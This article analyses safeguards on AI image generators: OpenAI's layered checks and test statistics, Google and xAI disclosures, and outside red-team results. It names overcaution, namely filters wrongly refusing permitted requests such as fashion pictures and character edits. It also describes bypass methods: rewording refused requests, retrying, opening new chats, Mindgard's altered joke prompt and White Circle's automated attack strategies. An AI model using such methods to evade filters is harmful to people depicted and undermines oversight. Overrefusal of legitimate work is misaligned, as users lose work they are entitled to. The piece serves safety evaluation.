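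The copied instructions do not limit how often ChatGPT may try again. The tool call they define has fields for the prompt, the size and number of pictures, a transparent background and references to earlier images, but none for the user's original words or a previous refusal. OpenAI's software may add these separately. If it doesn't, any system that checks the call must judge the new prompt without them.

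Chat refusals had already blocked many permitted requests in OpenAI's own tests. Under the new rule against suggestions, users who made such requests would get a polite refusal and no help. They could still reword the request themselves, as Nover did, but the people most likely to persist may well be those who want something forbidden.

### Checking the new prompt against the old request

A more targeted remedy is to check the new prompt p₂ together with the refused request u₁ and the reason for the refusal, rather than alone. For example, a request for an invented politician looks more suspicious when it comes straight after one for a real politician in a compromising scene.

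Under the unofficial *Gemini 2.5 Flash* instructions, the chat model must pass on every request for a picture by writing a short tag, and any refusal because of the subject counts as a "critical failure". Since the chat model may not refuse, it has no occasion to suggest a workaround. The image model decides whether to draw the picture and has access to the entire conversation, so it could detect that a request is a reworded version of a blocked one.

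That system gives up the protection that chat refusals add, so its safety then depends on how well the image model and its filters use the conversation. The instructions also don't specify what the chat model should tell the user when the image model refuses. Google may have changed the arrangement since. In the Guardian's test, Gemini accepted the second request even though the first was presumably still in the conversation. Access to earlier messages does little to prevent this if the model judges each request mainly by its wording.

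OpenAI says the safety monitor for its current image models is trained to reason about "prompt intent" and checks all text and images given to the image tool. That would include a photograph of a politician attached to a mild prompt, but OpenAI doesn't say in this description whether the monitor also sees requests that the chat model refused before calling the tool.

Judging intent from the conversation risks letting one bad request count against every later one. Someone who asks for a forbidden picture, accepts the refusal and then asks for a picture of a coffee cup should get it. The check should therefore use the earlier request only to interpret a related one, for instance to judge whether the new picture would serve the purpose that led to the refusal. It should also allow for users who comply with the rules by accepting a real alternative, such as someone who wanted a bloody battle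 but settles for soldiers resting in camp.

### Remembering refusals and limiting retries

A user can escape a check on the conversation by opening a new chat. A company could prevent this by recording refusals by account. OpenAI does something similar for biological risks, looking for patterns of misuse in conversations and sometimes suspending accounts. For pictures of politicians, the company would need to distinguish small variations on one forbidden request from several unrelated requests that its filters wrongly blocked. Otherwise it would punish users for its own mistakes, and they would have no way of knowing why it had become so strict with them.

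A limit on the number of retries is simpler. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success per try, three tries succeed about 14% of the time, compared with 40% for ten. If a wrongly refused user has an even chance of getting each rewording accepted, three tries would be enough for 87.5% of such users. The limit affects honest users fairly little because their requests are closer to what the filters accept. But this works only if wrongful refusals are mostly a matter of chance or wording. If a filter consistently misjudges a whole subject, as Copilot Designer did with "pro life", the limit only makes people give up sooner.

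The results for Qwen also suggest that a limit of five tries per prompt would prevent only about half of the failures that a very persistent person could find. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 771 prompts with five tries each, half as many as with 150. A limit makes most sense for retries that the assistant starts by itself, where the company fully controls the number and no user is waiting for a chance to explain.

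Another approach is to correct the picture so that the user has less reason to retry. In *SafeEditor* (2025), a model compares a finished picture with the content policy. If it finds a problem, it describes the smallest change that would fix it, and the system makes that change. For a film poster with too much blood, this is much better than a refusal or a poster about something else. It doesn't help when the main content of the picture is forbidden. The product should tell the user what it has changed.

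### Helping people whom the filter wrongly refused

Useful suggestions matter most to people who did nothing wrong. In the forum thread *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT’s image-generation tools almost useless*, one user describes making several pictures of an original character and having ordinary edits refused moments after ChatGPT had accepted very similar ones. A different scene or a lecture on policy would not help this user, for whom the best outcome is the picture they asked for.

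For this reason, reviewing the original request again is often better than trying a new wording. A slower and more capable model could review the refused request with its context and either allow it or confirm the refusal. The user would not have to find a euphemism, and the company would learn which of its refusals were wrong. Repeated reviews of the same request would also need a limit, because a reviewer whose decisions vary is another filter with its own q.

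If the review confirms the refusal, the assistant can still suggest something else, as long as it accurately describes how the suggestion differs from the request. For someone writing about corruption, it could offer a caricature of an invented minister and state that the minister will not resemble anyone in office. An output check could then compare the picture with that statement. In Nover's test, such a check would have stopped the image of a slightly wider Trump, even though OpenAI's rules allowed a cartoon of Trump himself.

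## ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5: a reasoning model checks inputs and outputs

In 2026, OpenAI gave much of the work of enforcing its image rules to a multimodal model that it calls a safety reasoning model. This model checks the text and pictures that go into the image generator, and then the finished picture. OpenAI described it in the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April and Images 2.5 on 8 September.

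### The checks in order

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) separates "upstream refusals", which happen before a request reaches the image generator, from "downstream blocking", which happens afterwards. For example, if a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks ChatGPT to turn it into a police mugshot, the request could be refused upstream or blocked downstream.

In Images 2.0, safety classifiers first judged whether the request broke the rules. The word "mugshot" is harmless, so they would probably have let the request through. The safety reasoning model then checked all the text and images going to the generator, including the neighbour's photograph, and could block the request. If it didn't, the generator made the picture and the same model checked the result before the user saw it.

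In the 2025 system for GPT-4o, a reasoning model checked only finished pictures, while classifiers checked prompts and uploads. OpenAI later extended the reasoning model's checks to the inputs. This matters for requests like this one, where the harm comes from combining an ordinary photograph with ordinary words.

Images 2.5 kept this order but changed the first stage, which OpenAI now describes as policy checks by a large language model instead of safety classifiers. Staff can change a language model's rules by editing its written policy, whereas a classifier usually has to be retrained. But a language model is probably slower, and a cleverly worded request might influence its judgment. OpenAI did not explain the change or test its effect separately.

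In April, OpenAI described the safety reasoning model as trained to reason about content policies. The September card adds "prompt intent" and a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts to catch malicious edits. OpenAI may have improved the system or just described it more fully, since the April version already received both text and pictures.

The table compares these arrangements with the safeguards that OpenAI listed for DALL-E 3.

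| Stage | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, 2023 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks on the request | Chat refusals, input classifiers, blocklists | Safety classifiers | Policy checks by a language model |
| Rewriting for safety | ChatGPT removed names and made brands generic | Not listed as a safeguard | Not listed as a safeguard |
| Check on what enters the generator | Perhaps the blocklists | Safety reasoning model | Safety reasoning model |
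| Check on the finished picture | Output classifiers | Safety reasoning model | Safety reasoning model |

### What became of rewriting

Neither 2026 card mentions prompt rewriting or prompt transformation by name, although a chat model still revises prompts in OpenAI's conversational interface for developers.

The thinking mode of Images 2.0 still does something similar to the old safety rewriting. It reasons about a request, can search the web and can make several pictures from one prompt. OpenAI trained it to "safely transform" adversarial requests into safe ones through safe completions, a method that teaches a model to give the most helpful answer the rules allow. For example, a request for a gory battle might produce a battle without gore.

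For the user, this could look much like ChatGPT's rewriting in 2023. Users could extract the 2023 rules from the system prompt, but they couldn't do the same with behavior learned in training, because it isn't stored as text. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the model writes a new prompt or plans a different picture, or whether it tells the user what it changed.

### What the layers caught in April

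OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Another model graded each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then measured how many of the forbidden ones each check would have caught. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
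| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two modes ended with almost the same share of undetected forbidden pictures. Thinking mode made far fewer forbidden pictures, but the checks caught only 87.5% of them, compared with 96.1% in instant mode. Thinking mode had probably made the blatant requests safe, which left the checks with harder cases. Making fewer forbidden pictures would matter much more if a check failed.

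The results also show how well the two checks complement each other. In instant mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the forbidden pictures and the image check missed 12.7%. If these failures were independent, the share missed by both would be:

0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 2.9%

That is about 20 pictures, and the actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. So the checks mostly failed on different pictures. This is encouraging, because most of DALL-E 3's safeguards worked on text and could fail together.

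The test does not show how many permitted pictures the checks would have blocked. Neither card gives a general over-refusal rate, so a system that refused every request would score perfectly on the 2026 measures. OpenAI had published such a rate for GPT-4o in 2025.

Images can also be dangerous because of the information in them, which a filter for nudity or blood would miss. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by requesting images such as infographics about making toxins, and a bioweapons expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI therefore wrote a separate biological policy for images, which the safety reasoning model applies to everything that enters or leaves the generator.

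### Images 2.5 against Images 2.0

OpenAI offered Images 2.5 in two versions, Sunburst and the faster Flare. In September it tested both versions and Images 2.0 on a set of adversarial prompts, and sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures that the safeguards would have let through. Here are the overall results and those for three categories.

| Prompts | Version | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
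|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| | 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| | 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| | 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| | 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |
| | 2.5 Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| | 2.5 Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
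| Extremism | Images 2.0 | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.56% |
| | 2.5 Sunburst | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| | 2.5 Flare | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

Most of the violent prompts led to a picture that OpenAI's rules allow, so the checks had to block relatively few of them, but they had to block nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts. A weakness in the checks would therefore do the most damage with sexual content, where fake pictures of real people are a particular concern.

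A "safe" picture may also be useless. The table doesn't show whether the picture reasonably answered the acceptable part of the request or was unrelated to it.

In instant mode, the rate of unsafe pictures shown by Images 2.0 was 1.64% in this test, up from 0.87% in April. OpenAI does not explain the increase. It may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards, so figures from different cards don't reliably show whether the product is getting safer.

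### Why the differences could be chance

OpenAI compared the versions with an exact McNemar test, which suits experiments that send the same prompts to two systems. The test ignores prompts on which both systems failed or both succeeded. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the old version showed an unsafe picture, and c the number on which only the new one did. If the versions are equally safe, each of these prompts is like a coin toss. The test asks how often b + c tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the real one:

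p = 2 · P(X ≤ min(b, c)), with a maximum of 1

Here X is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The percentages for sexual prompts fit a set of 193, with four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. The comparison most favorable to Sunburst assumes that Images 2.0 also failed on the prompt Sunburst failed on, which leaves three prompts on which only Images 2.0 failed. If either version were equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these prompts, the same version would fail on all three a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The fall from 2.56% to zero for extremism fits a single unsafe picture in a set of 39, which is no evidence of improvement.

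The overall difference is closer to statistical significance. If the September test used about 3,100 prompts, as the April one did, the rates correspond to roughly 51 unsafe pictures for Images 2.0 and 34 for Sunburst. If those failures all came from different prompts, p would be about 0.08. Sunburst may well be safer, but the test had too few failures to show whether it is.

Both new versions produced significantly more safe pictures overall, and the safeguards blocked significantly fewer requests. The evidence of change therefore seems stronger for the generator, or for how the system interprets requests, than for the share of failures. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three would have passed the significance threshold by chance even if nothing had changed.

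### Why the rates don't apply to ordinary use

OpenAI wrote the test prompts to produce forbidden pictures, and most people never send such requests. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. Multiplying that number by 1.09% treats every request as an attack, so the result of 44 million unsafe pictures a week is meaningless.

An estimate would need the share of requests that are hostile, h, as well as the rate at which they succeed, s:

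unsafe pictures from hostile requests = 4 billion × h × s

If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, a success rate of 1.09% would produce about 4,400 unsafe pictures a week. At one in a million, it would produce 44. OpenAI has not published this share, h, in either card. The real success rate could also be higher than in the test, which used a fixed set of prompts and so left out retries.

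Images 2.6, released on 4 November, adds short animations, which complicate the output check because a sequence can break the rules even if every frame looks acceptable by itself. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI added controls for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. In a test of still pictures with 3,077 adversarial prompts, the safeguards missed unsafe pictures for 1.72% of prompts with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare. OpenAI found no significant overall difference from Images 2.5.

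### What Google and xAI disclose

Google's current image models include Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes it as part of a family of natively multimodal reasoning models. Its short safety summary lists filtering and labelling of training data, red-teaming, evaluations that cover child safety and representation, and an invisible watermark. These measures come before or after a user's request. Unlike OpenAI's cards, the summary doesn't describe the checks on the request itself.

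In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a filter labelled IMAGE_SAFETY blocks whole categories of clothing in legitimate fashion pictures and forces small businesses back to expensive photo shoots. One complaint can't show how common this problem is, and OpenAI's 2026 tests don't measure it either.

Google's help page on prompt rewriting for Imagen is of little use for understanding Nano Banana, because a multimodal model can interpret a request without a separate rewriter.

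xAI has been more explicit about rewriting. A 2025 copy of its developer documentation, hosted by Apidog, explains that a chat model revised every image prompt before the image model received it. xAI's *Model Capabilities* names grok-imagine-image-2.0 in its current examples. A page from a company that resells access, OpenCreator's *Grok Imagine*, advertises that the interface returns the enhanced prompt, so some rewriting may remain even on xAI's direct route for developers, though a reseller's page is weak evidence. A revised prompt would in any case show only how the wording changed, without revealing which safety checks the request passed.

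### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI's prompts were meant to ask for forbidden pictures, but Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found a prompt that didn't specify any subject. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes how the company slightly altered a popular joke prompt and got ChatGPT to make pictures of severe injuries, sexual posing and nudity.

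Mindgard reported its findings to OpenAI in May 2026 and received an automated reply. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard said that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said ChatGPT had chosen the subjects of its "own volition". A simpler explanation is that the unusual wording steered the model towards such pictures. Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale seems to agree, since he attributes the results to the training data.

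A prompt like this contains little evidence of intent, so the check on the finished picture has to catch the problem. The security company Malwarebytes pointed out that neither of the layers described in OpenAI's documentation had stopped it. Mindgard's examples prove that such failures occurred, but the BBC's report gives no failure rate. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the method also worked on Grok.

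White Circle, another AI security company, did measure success rates. Its automated system, RISE, searches for general strategies that get nude pictures past a product's safeguards and uses each strategy to write many prompts. One model writes the attacks and another judges the pictures. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, an attack counted as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules.

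| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 13.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 (Images 2.0) | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |

The 13% that Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes to ChatGPT in its headline was the result for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI has retired. The current models did better, but that doesn't show that rewriting was a bad safeguard, because OpenAI had also replaced the generator and the other checks.

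OpenAI found unsafe pictures for 2.07% of sexual prompts with Images 2.0 and 1.04% with Flare, a difference that could be chance. In White Circle's tests, by contrast, attacks succeeded more than twice as often on Flare as on Images 2.0. White Circle's rates are higher than OpenAI's partly because it counted three pictures at a time. If each picture had an independent chance of failing, its rates would correspond to about 1.1% per picture for Images 2.0 and 2.7% for Flare. The two sets of results may rank the models differently because RISE looks for strategies that work, while OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts.

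According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suggested that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that companies had put capabilities ahead of safeguards. White Circle hasn't established either explanation. Its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent tests because the companies now set their own standards and publish their own results. White Circle has a commercial interest in such tests, but its disagreement with OpenAI over Flare is a good reason to have them.

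Outside testers also need to say how they reached the model. AI or Not (2026), a company that sells tools for detecting AI-made content, asked 16 image models for fake identity documents and got past the safeguards in 92% of 75 attempts. OpenAI and Recraft were the only companies whose consumer apps resisted requests for minors' documents, and AI or Not urged both to apply the same protection wherever people can use their models.
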